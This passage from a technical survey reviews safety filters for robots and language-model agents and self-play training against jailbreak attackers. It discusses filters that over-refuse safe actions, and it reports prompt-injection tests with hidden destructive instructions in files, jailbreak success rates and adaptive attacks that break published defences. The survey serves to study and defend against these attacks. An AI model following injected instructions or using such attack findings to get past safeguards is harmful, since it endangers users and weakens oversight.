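### Are filters too cautious?

Engineers often complain that filters stop systems from doing useful work. The S40's slow crossing is one example. Cao and Bansal found a more extreme one in a simulation where a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the world model, a filter that treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe had the fewest failures, but the arm often stalled without finishing.

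Nguyen and colleagues reply that worst-case analysis is only as cautious as the conditions it covers. Engineers certify a lift for all loads up to 300 kilograms, not for 95 percent of them, and nobody considers that overcautious. If a robot guards against events that don't matter, the designer should remove them from the operational design domain. The gameplay filter helps because it records the simulated fall that triggered each intervention, so the designer can decide whether that fall was worth preventing.

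This works well for pushes on a robot, where a designer can choose a force and defend the choice. It works less well for people, because a driver who has never braked at 10 metres per second squared in ordinary traffic may still do so once, and a designer who has excluded that case has accepted the risk of a crash. Oh and colleagues' theorem doesn't solve this problem, because it compares a filtered policy only with policies that are safe under the same assumptions. If the designer assumes that the leading car may stop dead, the follower will keep 33 metres back. The theorem shows that no safe policy does better under that assumption, but the assumption may be unreasonable.

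Some of the filter's caution comes from its own errors, and designers can reduce that caution without narrowing the action bound. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) describes a filter that tests many random continuations of the proposed action and intervenes only if none is safe. If the filter intervenes after testing about 1,600 samples, there is 99.9 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of the continuations it could have drawn were safe. The filter can still miss a rare safe continuation, but it seldom intervenes when there are many.

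Mootz and colleagues study how missing information makes a safety filter refuse safe actions. Suppose two scenes differ only in the position of a block, and the same push on a ball is safe in one but causes a collision in the other. If the world model's internal state omits the block's position, the filter can't distinguish the scenes and must refuse the push in both to prevent the collision. The researchers group similar internal states and actions, then count the safe actions that share a group with an unsafe one. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions do, a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 30 percent of safe actions to catch every recorded hazard.

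They compared three ways of building the filter in a simulated navigation task, all calibrated to accept an unsafe action with the same small probability. A separate network trained only to recognise danger refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Calibration doesn't reveal such differences, because even a badly trained filter can meet the limit by refusing more actions. A limit of 1 percent also requires at least 99 recorded unsafe actions. The calibration assumes that future hazards will resemble the recorded ones, and an attacker can make that assumption false. *AnySafe* (2025) makes a similar calibration level adjustable, and stricter settings keep a robot further from the forbidden region.

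A filter may also enforce a rule that doesn't apply to the current user, because most learned filters have one failure set fixed in training. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as an instruction to avoid a certain object. The filter reduced violations but generalized only partly to rules it wasn't trained on. When a person is in control, a filter can also make corrections that suit them. *Safety with Agency* (2025) does this for assisted car racing by changing the driver's actions as little as safety allows.

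Much of a safety filter's excess caution around people comes from assuming that the robot will never learn more about their intentions, an assumption that *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) criticises in conventional filters. A filter can instead include the robot's belief about those intentions in its state, as Hu and colleagues did for the car approaching a pedestrian. The 2026 paper adds a way to verify neural networks that approximate such a filter. This kind of filter is less cautious, but Hu and colleagues' tests showed that it can fail when its assumption about people is wrong.

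## Building filters for language-model agents

A car's filter can compute its safety value from a gap and two speeds. An agent built on a language model, such as one that shops online or edits files, has only a transcript of what it has read, written and done. The transcript grows at every step and almost never repeats, so a designer cannot tabulate a safety value for every possible transcript. The designer can instead train a neural network to estimate the value from the text, or replace the text with a short list of facts and compute the value from those.

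### Learning the value from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues train a network of this kind, which they call ReGuard. They start from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about one billion parameters, and let it act in a simulator. The simulator tracks the true state of the world and returns the safety margin after each action. This margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a car, and the budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent. The training signal therefore depends on what happened in the simulator, not on whether the agent's text looked dangerous.

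A language model normally computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. ReGuard uses these scores as safety values. Each score estimates the smallest margin the agent will reach if it takes an action and then does its best to stay safe. Training fits the scores to the discounted safety equation, without the minimum over an opponent's actions:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) m(s′) + γ min{ m(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

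Here z is the text so far, a is the agent's action, and s′ and z′ are the state of the world and the text after that action. In the driving tasks, a further term rewards reaching the end of the track. A negative score marks an action as unsafe, and the action with the highest score is the fallback. One network therefore supplies both the monitor and the fallback policy.

Text causes two complications. A sentence takes many tokens, but the world changes only once the agent has finished it, so the program keeps the current margin for tokens in the middle of a sentence and does not discount them. The model must also keep writing sensible language, so Pandya and colleagues let the network choose only among tokens that are plausible under the original model. The usual method, a penalty for departing from the original model, would shift the scores and make their sign meaningless.

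### What ReGuard learned to do

In the driving simulation, a car travels at a constant 10 metres per second past two obstacles. Every half second, the model reads a description of the scene and steers left, right or straight on. With ReGuard's own policy driving, the car reached the end safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A controller trained in the same way, but on the car's true position and heading instead of text descriptions, succeeded in 85.2 percent of runs, about eight points more, and failed in 13.2 percent.

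Much larger general-purpose models did far worse without special training. GPT-5 succeeded in 39.5 percent of runs, GPT-4o in 31.7 percent, and the largest Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models tested in about 22 percent. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and ran with minimal reasoning, and the others date from 2024. The comparison shows that training on outcomes helped at that time, but it is weak evidence about what current models could do.

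Most of the mistakes ReGuard's monitor made were letting unsafe actions through. It correctly passed 99 percent of the actions after which its fallback could keep the car safe, but caught only 56 percent of those after which the fallback failed. Yet the monitor and the controller that saw the true state agreed almost perfectly on which situations were still recoverable.

These results are compatible because the training equation assumes the best possible driving after the current action. The value therefore estimates whether an excellent driver could recover, but the fallback does not drive that well. Pandya and colleagues likewise conclude that the value overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The filter theorem requires a monitor that correctly evaluates the actual fallback, so its guarantee does not apply here. An engineer could freeze the fallback and train a second value on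 its actual results by replacing the maximum over a′ with the fallback's action.

The researchers also compared ReGuard with the usual kind of guardrail, which blocks outputs it classifies as unsafe. They trained a version of LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Stopping the simulation at each alarm prevented crashes but did not help the car reach its goal, and a real moving car can't be halted in this way. Even with a capable recovery policy attached, the classifier helped little because its alarms came too late. The simulated car has a turning radius of 12 metres, so it must start turning at least 12 metres before a wall across its path, but a check of the next half second covers only 5 metres.

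In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under a $50 budget by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the untrained one-billion-parameter model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems. The task also doesn't need a language model, since a short program that removes the five most expensive items would succeed whenever success is possible.

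### A simulated user who never adapts

The third test comes closest to an interaction between an AI and a person. ReGuard gives spoken-style advice, and a second language model with fixed instructions plays the driver. One version of the driver has no special personality, while a stubborn version obeys only advice that sounds urgent and otherwise does the opposite. When ReGuard stepped in only if the driver's intended action looked unsafe, the failure rate fell from 54.7 to 25.4 percent for the ordinary driver and from 67.8 to 57.1 percent for the stubborn one. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so the test measured its ability to persuade the driver more than its ability to judge the road.

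The simulated driver neither adapts to ReGuard nor tries to make it fail. The test is therefore a control problem with one decision-maker, and a good result does not show that ReGuard would work with a user who adapts. A real driver, for example, might start to ignore an assistant that always sounds urgent. Pandya and colleagues mention the worst-case version of their value in a footnote but do not compute it for these tasks. They offer no formal guarantee, and their training needs a simulator that reports harm reliably, which few agent applications have.

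### Asking a general-purpose model to predict harm

A designer without a simulator can ask a language model what an action would lead to. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a computer. Before each action, a second model describes the likely next screen and the longer-term effects, and lists any rules the action would break. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent must revise its plan. The paper reports safety scores above 97.6 percent on two benchmarks. However, the long-term risk is only the model's prediction, not a computed safety value.

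*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with newer models. When a forecast could block actions in digital office work, GPT-5.6-Terra's score for following the rules rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task completion fell from 89.8 to 85.2. In simulated household tasks, its rate of unsafe actions rose from 6.1 to 12.7 percent. Gemini-3.7-Flash, however, completed 33 percent of household tasks with confirmed safety, up from 20 percent. Averaged over four models, the forecasts multiplied token use by about six in the office tasks and three in the household tasks.

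The forecasts were often unreliable. Because most steps are harmless, a model could be accurate overall while missing many of the risky ones. Its forecasts of safety also became much worse further ahead. When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and reconsider, whatever the forecast contains. A value that someone can check is still needed, even with newer models.

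### Replacing the transcript with a few facts

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, define the state by hand. Their main example is an agent that works in a file system and must change a protected file after getting confirmation. An engineer reduces the transcript to four true-or-false facts:

- whether the agent is in the protected directory
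- whether it has permission to write
- whether it has confirmation
- whether it has made a destructive call

Four facts, each true or false, give 16 states. The agent has six calls, including one that halts and hands control to a person, so there are 96 combinations of state and call. The filter is a list of the calls the agent may make in each state, and it always includes halting.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions about this description. The first, called the Markov assumption, is that the facts and the chosen call contain everything that affects the next state, so the rest of the transcript adds no information. Second, harm is permanent, so a harmful state can never count as safe again. Third, the agent can always halt safely. Fourth, the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever controller made it.

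### Computing the worst-case risk

Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k calls, over all controllers that obey the filter. It is 1 in a harmful state and 0 after the agent has halted. In every other state V_0 is 0, and

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′, and the sum is over every possible s′. V measures risk, so a high V is bad. The maximum is over the agent's own calls, so the language model behind the filter takes the role of the virtual adversary, while the environment responds randomly.

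Suppose harm requires a delete followed by a send, and each call has a 12 percent chance of doing nothing. With one call left after a delete, the risk of harm is 0.88. If nothing has been deleted yet, the risk is 0.88 × 0.88, or 0.77, with two calls left, and 0.96 with three, because the agent can then retry a call that did nothing. If the filter forbids sending after a delete, the risk is zero at every stage.

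Nobody knows the true probabilities P, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past calls. Around each estimate they place a confidence set, C(s, a), which contains all the probabilities that the data have not ruled out. The recursion then also takes the worst case over these sets:

V̄_k(s) = max over permitted a, max over q in C(s, a), of Σ q(s′) V̄_{k−1}(s′)

The inner maximum is easy to compute by moving as much probability as the set allows from the safest outcomes to the riskiest. With a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent, every set contains the true probabilities. When they all do, V̄ is at least the true worst-case risk V, because each step maximises over a set that includes the true probabilities. The bound covers every controller that obeys the filter, so a company can replace its language model without repeating the calculation.

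The size of the set depends on how many examples the logs contain. Because agents choose their calls in response to earlier results, the number of examples depends on the outcomes. Baheri and Wei therefore fix the number of examples before looking at the data and discard any extras. If a combination has too few examples, its set contains every probability distribution over the outcomes that the engineer has listed as possible.

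The confidence sets are wide even with plenty of data. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and none of 4,000 logged examples was harmful. At 95 percent confidence across 96 combinations, the method must allow for a 3.2 percent chance of harm per call, or 28 percent over ten calls. A filter with a risk budget of 5 percent would therefore forbid the call if the agent could repeat it ten times.

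The engineer's lists of possible outcomes therefore matter as much as the statistics. A call that reads a file can't delete it, so the list for that call omits deletion and the recursion gives it zero probability. If the engineer leaves out a possible outcome, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Deciding what to forbid

Ideally, a filter would keep risk within a set limit and never interfere with an agent that is already safe enough. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter doesn't always exist. Suppose the risk limit is 50 percent and the agent is equally likely to face either of two situations, each of which offers a reckless call that always causes harm.

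An agent that is reckless in only one of the situations stays within the limit, so the filter would have to permit the reckless call in both. But then an agent that is reckless in both causes harm every time. The filter can't distinguish these agents because it has no information about what an agent would have done in the situation that didn't occur.

Baheri and Wei's program starts by permitting every call, then forbids them one at a time until the bound on risk is within the budget. It prioritizes removing calls that add a lot of risk and that a competent agent would rarely need. The program always finishes because it can keep forbidding calls until the agent can only halt, which carries no risk. Baheri and Wei don't claim that it finds the best filter.

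On a small grid where the true probabilities were known, the bound certified a risk of 7.2 percent, while the true worst case was 0.9 percent. The bound also held for all 200 fresh sets of logs, 100 at each of two sizes. It was cautious in these tests, and the filter forbade half of the available moves.

### A certificate of zero risk that failed

In the file-system example, the logs came from a competent agent that never took a dangerous route. Baheri and Wei built five filters from the same kind of logs and tested each with a controller that tried to cause harm:

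| How the filter uses the logs | Certified risk | Harm caused by the adversarial controller | Combinations forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats logged frequencies as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certifies only the agent that made the logs | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forbids anything seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0% | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Uses the confidence sets | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |

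The plug-in filter (top row) gave every unseen hazard a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and permitted everything. Under this filter, the adversarial controller caused harm every time. The confidence-set filter used worst-case assumptions for the same unseen calls and forbade four of the 96 combinations. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of safety if the agent that produced it never tried anything dangerous.

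Baheri and Wei then tested the confidence-set filter on language models without refitting it. The seven controllers were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, each model run at two settings of randomness. In about a quarter of the episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something destructive. Without the filter, the controllers' rates of harm ranged from 0 to 84.7 percent of episodes. With it, no harm occurred in 1,050 episodes. Each controller had 150 of these episodes, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate of harm with the filter is at most 2 percent.

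The largest model caused harm only when it encountered a hidden instruction. At its less random setting, it caused harm in 31 of 39 such episodes without the filter. The filter blocked one call in each of the 39, and the model's success rate stayed at 55.3 percent. The filter raised a mid-sized model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. That model tended to skip the confirmation step, but it went back to get the confirmation when the filter blocked its call and prompted it again. These are small models from 2024, so their success rates don't predict those of current agents, but the bound on harm doesn't depend on the model's capability.

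### Counterparties who adapt

The filter can withstand hidden instructions because they change only what the agent tries to do. The file system still responds to each call as before, and the worst case already covers a deceived agent as one possible controller. A strategic counterparty, by contrast, is part of the environment. For example, a seller might deliver honestly while the agent's orders are small and cheat on the first large one, or recognise the agent's model and treat it differently. The logged frequencies then don't describe what the seller will do next, and the assumptions behind the bound exclude this case.

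An engineer could account for such a seller by ignoring the logs for every call the seller answers and allowing any probabilities over the listed replies. Baheri and Wei's method already does this when data are missing. The recursion then becomes a zero-sum game against the agent and the seller together, and the bound holds whatever strategy the seller uses. However, the filter must forbid a payment if any listed reply could cause unacceptable harm, unless the agent can first rule out that reply, such as by putting the money in escrow.

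*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) models the environment as a player from the start. A language model translates a company's written manual into formal rules, such as that an agent must check the distance before booking any travel. A program then turns the rules into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its outcome. The game marks calls that break a rule at once or make a later violation unavoidable, as well as calls that bring the task closer to completion, so the filter can suggest a next step when it blocks a call.

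This advice makes a large difference to weaker models. On a set of simulated banking tasks, the share that Llama 3.1 completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 0 to 76 percent. For the stronger Qwen3.6, it rose from 82 to 90 percent. The game needs no probabilities, but its rules must be correct, and Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their translation process can't guarantee this. Another language model also has to sort free-text replies into the game's categories, and a hostile counterparty who writes some of those replies could try to mislead it.

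### When the facts leave something out

Baheri and Wei's Markov assumption can fail even without a hostile party. If the engineer forgot to record confirmation, two transcripts could share the same facts even though the next call would have different effects. Let η be the largest difference between the outcome probabilities for two transcripts that share the same facts, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all outcomes. The missing history can then move at most η/2 of the probability from safe to harmful outcomes at each call, so the bound on harm rises by at most Tη/2 over T calls.

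In the file-system example, T is 10 and the measured η is 0.08, so the bound could rise by up to 0.4, while the whole risk budget is only 0.05. An engineer can get a tighter figure than 0.4 by rerunning the recursion with the confidence sets widened by η. The bound does not rise if the lists of outcomes show that no permitted sequence of calls can lead to harm. But if some permitted calls carry a small risk, even slight dependence on history could use up the budget.

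The figure of 0.08 is only indicative. Baheri and Wei obtained it by grouping the logs by the previous state and comparing what happened next. When they shuffled the group labels, which removes any real dependence, differences of up to about 0.20 still appeared by chance, so the measured value is indistinguishable from noise. When they also grouped by the previous call, the estimate rose to 0.17, with a noise level of 0.51. At η = 0.17, the formula would allow a rise of 0.85.

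Neither measurement can detect dependence on earlier events, and neither covers calls that the logs don't contain. The theorem requires the largest difference over every possible history, which could be zero or far above 0.08. The test is still useful for finding mistakes. When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the fact about confirmation, it flagged four of the seven combinations that had enough data. But a list of facts that passes the test may still be inadequate. For example, logs of small orders would not reveal the seller who cheats on the first large one.

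ReGuard takes the full text as input, so it does not depend on an engineer's list of facts, but nobody can bound its errors. The hand-made description is the better basis for a safety claim when the agent has few tools and irreversible harm is clearly defined, because a reviewer can inspect the facts, the lists of outcomes and the forbidden calls. The hand-made description is much harder to apply to an assistant that gives open-ended advice.

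### Filtering an answer as the model writes it

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) filters open-ended text token by token. A token's value is the probability that the finished answer will be safe if the model picks that token and then continues as usual. The filter discards every token whose value is below a threshold c, and the model chooses among the rest. If the values are exact and some token always passes, the finished answer is safe with a probability of at least c.

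This guarantee concerns expected safety, so a threshold of 0.9 allows one unsafe answer in ten. Baheri and Wei's bound is also a probability, but it covers the worst controller over a whole sequence of actions. Einbinder and colleagues consider a single answer from one known model and leave out the user's reaction.

In practice, a small classifier has to estimate the values, and the proof of a minimum level of safety no longer applies. The remaining guarantee is that, after calibration on safe examples, the filter changes at most a chosen share of the answers that would have been safe anyway. This limit protects the model's usefulness, but a poor classifier could satisfy it while missing most unsafe answers.

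In tests on three sets of prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84 to 93.5 percent, from 76 to 93.5 percent and from 86 to 92.5 percent. The settings used allowed it to change up to 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe answers respectively. The same Llama model labelled the training data and judged the results, so the scores would miss any harm that the model fails to recognise. Like the calibrated filters for robots, this one gives little assurance against an attacker, such as a user who keeps rewording a request until a harmful answer gets through.

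## Training language models against adapting attackers

A developer can prepare a language model for users who keep rewording a request by training it against an attacker model that does the same. The attacker writes prompts, the defender model answers them, and a third model, called the reward model or judge, scores the answers. The attacker and defender both learn from the scores. The game's equilibrium is only a target for training. Unlike the safety filters described earlier, which use a game to decide what a system may do next, the trained defender answers users without computing anything about the game.

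*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method of this kind called Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025. A single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, to fool the defender. The attacker also wins if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't succeed by refusing everything.

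### The equilibrium theorem

In the theory behind Self-RedTeam, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal scores 0, and a safe, useful answer can score up to 1. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt scores at least 0 and therefore counts as safe.

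Let V be the average score when the equilibrium attacker plays the equilibrium defender, and let r(p) be that defender's average score on a particular prompt p. The proof takes two steps:

1. The defender could switch to refusing every prompt, which would score 0. At an equilibrium this switch brings no gain, so V ≥ 0.
2. The attacker could switch to sending p every time, which would make the average score r(p). This switch brings no gain either, so r(p) ≥ V.

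Together these give r(p) ≥ 0 for every prompt, including those the equilibrium attacker never sends. This is the saddle-point guarantee again, and the proof uses nothing specific to language.

### Where the guarantee weakens

At best, training ends near an equilibrium. Suppose each player could still gain up to ε by switching strategies. Step 1 then gives V ≥ −ε and step 2 gives r(p) ≥ V − ε, so the guarantee weakens to r(p) ≥ −2ε. With ε = 0.05, the average score on a prompt may be as low as −0.1. If the defender otherwise refuses that prompt, one answer in ten may be unsafe. At that rate, a user who sends the prompt ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Nobody can measure ε directly, because that would require finding the best of all possible attacks.

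Step 2 also assumes that the attacker can send any prompt, but the trained attacker only rewrites requests from one dataset, each as a single message. If it can't produce a certain kind of attack, the defender may stay weak against that kind even though neither player finds a way to gain.

The guarantee also applies only to the judge's scores. If the judge rates a harmful answer as safe, the defender may give that answer even at a perfect equilibrium.

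Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. Two learners can circle an equilibrium or spiral away from it, as in the earlier example where each player adjusts a single number. Their training also rewards correct formatting and preserving the meaning of the original request, so the game is no longer exactly zero-sum. Liu and colleagues treat these rewards as penalties that enforce rules on the players, so the theorem holds exactly only as the penalties grow without limit.

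### Attackers who are not exact opposites

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that attacker and defender should not have exactly opposite goals. In a zero-sum game, the attacker wins if it makes the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This is too easy for the attacker and teaches the defender little about harm.

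AdvGame, a method released in December 2025, gives the attacker a different goal. On a harmful request, the defender tries to steer the user towards safe, related information, and the attacker tries to make the defender comply. On a harmless request, the defender tries to comply, and the attacker tries to make it hold back. Neither player benefits from gibberish in either case.

AdvGame also uses two separate models. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Training one model towards opposing goals can also produce an attacker that declines to attack. AdvGame's judge picks the better of two answers, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them individually.

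Step 2 of the proof fails without the zero-sum assumption, because a prompt that hurts the defender need not benefit the attacker. Paulus and colleagues show instead that an idealised version of their game has exactly one equilibrium, which depends on a penalty that keeps each player close to its starting model. This penalty leaves some probability, however small, on every answer the original model might have given, so even the ideal defender isn't perfectly safe.

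The ideal defender also knows which request the attacker started from, while a real defender sees only the rewritten prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the real defender has to choose one answer for both cases.

### Safety for each sampled answer

Language models usually pick their answers partly at random, and the theorem for Self-RedTeam limits only the average score. Suppose a harmless question has a perfect answer that scores 1 and an unsafe answer that scores −1. A defender that gives each answer half the time averages 0. If the attacker does just as well by sending harmful requests that the defender always refuses, it gains nothing by sending the harmless question, so the defender can still give the unsafe answer half the time at equilibrium.

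*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) closes this gap by treating the game as sequential. The attacker moves first, and the defender must have a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Working backwards from the last move produces this solution, which game theorists call a subgame perfect equilibrium.

The proof assumes that for each prompt the defender can give a safe refusal that scores at least 0, so the highest possible score is also at least 0. If the defender sometimes gave an answer that scored below this maximum, it could raise its average by giving the best answer instead. So at equilibrium, every answer it might give has the highest possible score and therefore counts as safe. The assumption holds for the scoring Wen and colleagues use in training, where a safe refusal scores at least 0.5 on any prompt and an unsafe answer scores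 at most −0.5.

This guarantee is stronger, but mainly because it assumes more. The proof shows, without reference to the attacker, that a defender that always gives the top-scoring answer never gives one the judge scores as unsafe. Getting the best answer to every prompt is the hard part, and training directly improves only the answers to prompts that the attacker sends.

Wen and colleagues train two separate models alternately, holding one fixed while the other learns. They first train the attacker on examples of rewritten requests, because an ordinary model tends to refuse to write them.

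### What the training achieved

All three papers tested small open models released in 2024. Self-RedTeam used Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and two versions of Llama 3.1-8B, one with its safety training removed. AdvGame used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and MAGIC used both of these and Qwen2.5-14B. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, which all three papers tested. WildJailbreak and HarmBench are collections of ready-made attacks. The harmless prompts resemble attacks but contain no dangerous requests, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

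| Tested by | Defender | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | HarmBench attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4% | 27.8% | 99.2% | 33.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 16.1% | 97.9% | 34.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 69.6% | 31.6% | 100% | 29.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 98.4% | 28.6% |
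| Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame | 8.5% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 27.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1% | 36.3% | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 23.7% | 98.0% | 34.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | MAGIC | 19.8% | 5.5% | 96.8% | 33.2% |

The papers used different judges, so only rows from the same paper are directly comparable. Even so, both later methods clearly beat Self-RedTeam on these attacks, with little loss of helpfulness on this model.

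Helpfulness suffered more in other models. The Llama model trained with AdvGame answered only 69.9 percent of the harmless prompts, down from 98.8 percent, although its score on the Arena-Hard helpfulness test rose from 33.6 to 41.0. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weak Llama attacker that wrote too few difficult harmless prompts. MAGIC lowered the AlpacaEval score of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.1 to 31.0 percent. Self-RedTeam raised that model's score slightly, but only because Liu and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful conversations into the training. Without them, the score fell from 36.9 to 21.0 percent, while WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.2 percent of the time instead of 37.2 percent.

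### What the adapting attacker adds

Each paper also includes a defender trained against attacks that did not adapt, which helps separate the effect of the game from the effect of extra safety training. Helpfulness in this table is the Arena-Hard score for AdvGame and the AlpacaEval score for the others.

| Method and model | WildJailbreak success, fixed attacks | WildJailbreak success, adapting attacker | Helpfulness, fixed attacks | Helpfulness, adapting attacker |
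|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 35.5 | 38.1 |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% | 61.8 | 61.3 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% | 23.5 | 33.2 |

The adapting attacker made the defender safer in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame. In MAGIC, it made the defender more helpful but let more of these attacks through. Other design choices in AdvGame had larger effects than the adapting attacker. The attack success rate rose from 8.5 to 30.8 percent when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing them. It rose to 49.5 percent when Paulus and colleagues generated the training conversations with the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions.

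AdvGame was also less stable with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Paulus and colleagues don't consider this a general result, and other methods use GRPO, including MAGIC and two from June 2026. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) combines it with more detailed rewards and a staged curriculum, and *CHASE* (2026) alternates between updating the attacker and the defender.

### When the judge misses harm

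The experiment with one-at-a-time scoring also shows that a defender can learn to get high scores from a judge without a matching gain in safety. Both players scored better on validation prompts with that judge than with the one that makes comparisons, but the defender did worse on independent safety tests.

MAGIC's results call for similar caution. When Qwen2.5-7B answered plain harmful requests from HarmBench, Qwen3Guard, the judge used in training, rated 25.0 percent of the original model's answers harmful and 1.9 percent of the trained model's. In a separate test with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, the figures were 25.6 and 13.4 percent, almost the same for the original model but seven times as high for the trained one. Training with Qwen3Guard may not explain this gap, because other settings may have differed between the tests and Self-RedTeam, which was trained with a different judge,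 has a similar gap of 4.7 against 19.4 percent. The training clearly reduced harmful answers by either measure, but only Qwen3Guard's figure would support a claim of near-zero harm.

### When the attacker stops improving

The contest between Wen and colleagues' two models settled down late in training, which they interpreted as an equilibrium, but a contest can also settle because the attacker has stopped finding new attacks.

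*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with MAGIC, tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not trained against. An untrained attacker succeeded on 33.5 percent of harmful requests on average. MAGIC's attacker succeeded on 43.9 percent after 150 training steps but only 14.3 percent after 300, and beating an attacker that weak is very weak evidence that a defender is robust. Wen and colleagues stopped training MAGIC at step 200, so their published defender may have avoided the worst of this decline.

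Yu and colleagues describe two problems that make each other worse: the attacker keeps repeating a few successful tactics, and the defender forgets how to resist older ones. Their method sorts attacks into 120 types and rewards the attacker for using neglected types. It also stores successful attacks and keeps testing the defender on those that still seem dangerous. With these changes, the attacker's success rate on the four other models reached 67.7 percent after 300 steps. Self-play itself also seems to make attacks more varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, 86.3 percent of its attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic made up more than 30 percent under Self-RedTeam.

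### Attackers unlike those in training

All three papers tested their defenders against automated attack programs that had played no part in the training. These are the success rates on HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Tested by | Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
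| Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 44.4% | 63.8% | 43.9% |
| Wen and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 31.9% | 40.0% | 22.5% |
| Wen and colleagues | MAGIC | 25.3% | 35.6% | 11.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | DACE | 17.8% | 33.4% | 10.3% |

Training against one attacker therefore carries over to others. AdvGame did best against PAIR and TAP, which, like its own attacker, write readable prompts. It was no better than Self-RedTeam against GCG, whose prompts are not readable. In Liu and colleagues' own tests, Self-RedTeam cut PAIR's success rate on this model from 30.5 to 18.5 percent.

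Attacks spread over several messages were much harder to stop. Self-RedTeam and DACE had trained their defenders on single messages, while Wen and colleagues extended MAGIC's game to several turns for this test. The attacker in the extended game takes the defender's earlier replies into account. An attack counted as successful if any of ten strategies worked. The success rate was 94.9 percent against the original model, 89.9 percent against Self-RedTeam, 85.4 percent against MAGIC and 79.1 percent against DACE.

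Even these tests may overstate how well the defenders resist attacks, because the attack programs were not designed to beat these particular defenders. Paulus and colleagues, for instance, ran theirs with default settings. AdvGame's own attacker did adapt to its defender and succeeded on only 11.3 percent of requests with ten tries each, but the defender had already learned to resist that attacker. A more demanding test would train a new attacker against the finished defender, as researchers did with the walking robot's gameplay filter.

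Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, adapted their attacks to 12 published defences for language models. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although the success rates originally reported for most of them were near zero. Two defences let through as few as 1 percent of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. At least three of the 12 involved training the model on examples of attacks. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario. The researchers gave their attackers ample computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken but not how little computing power would be enough.

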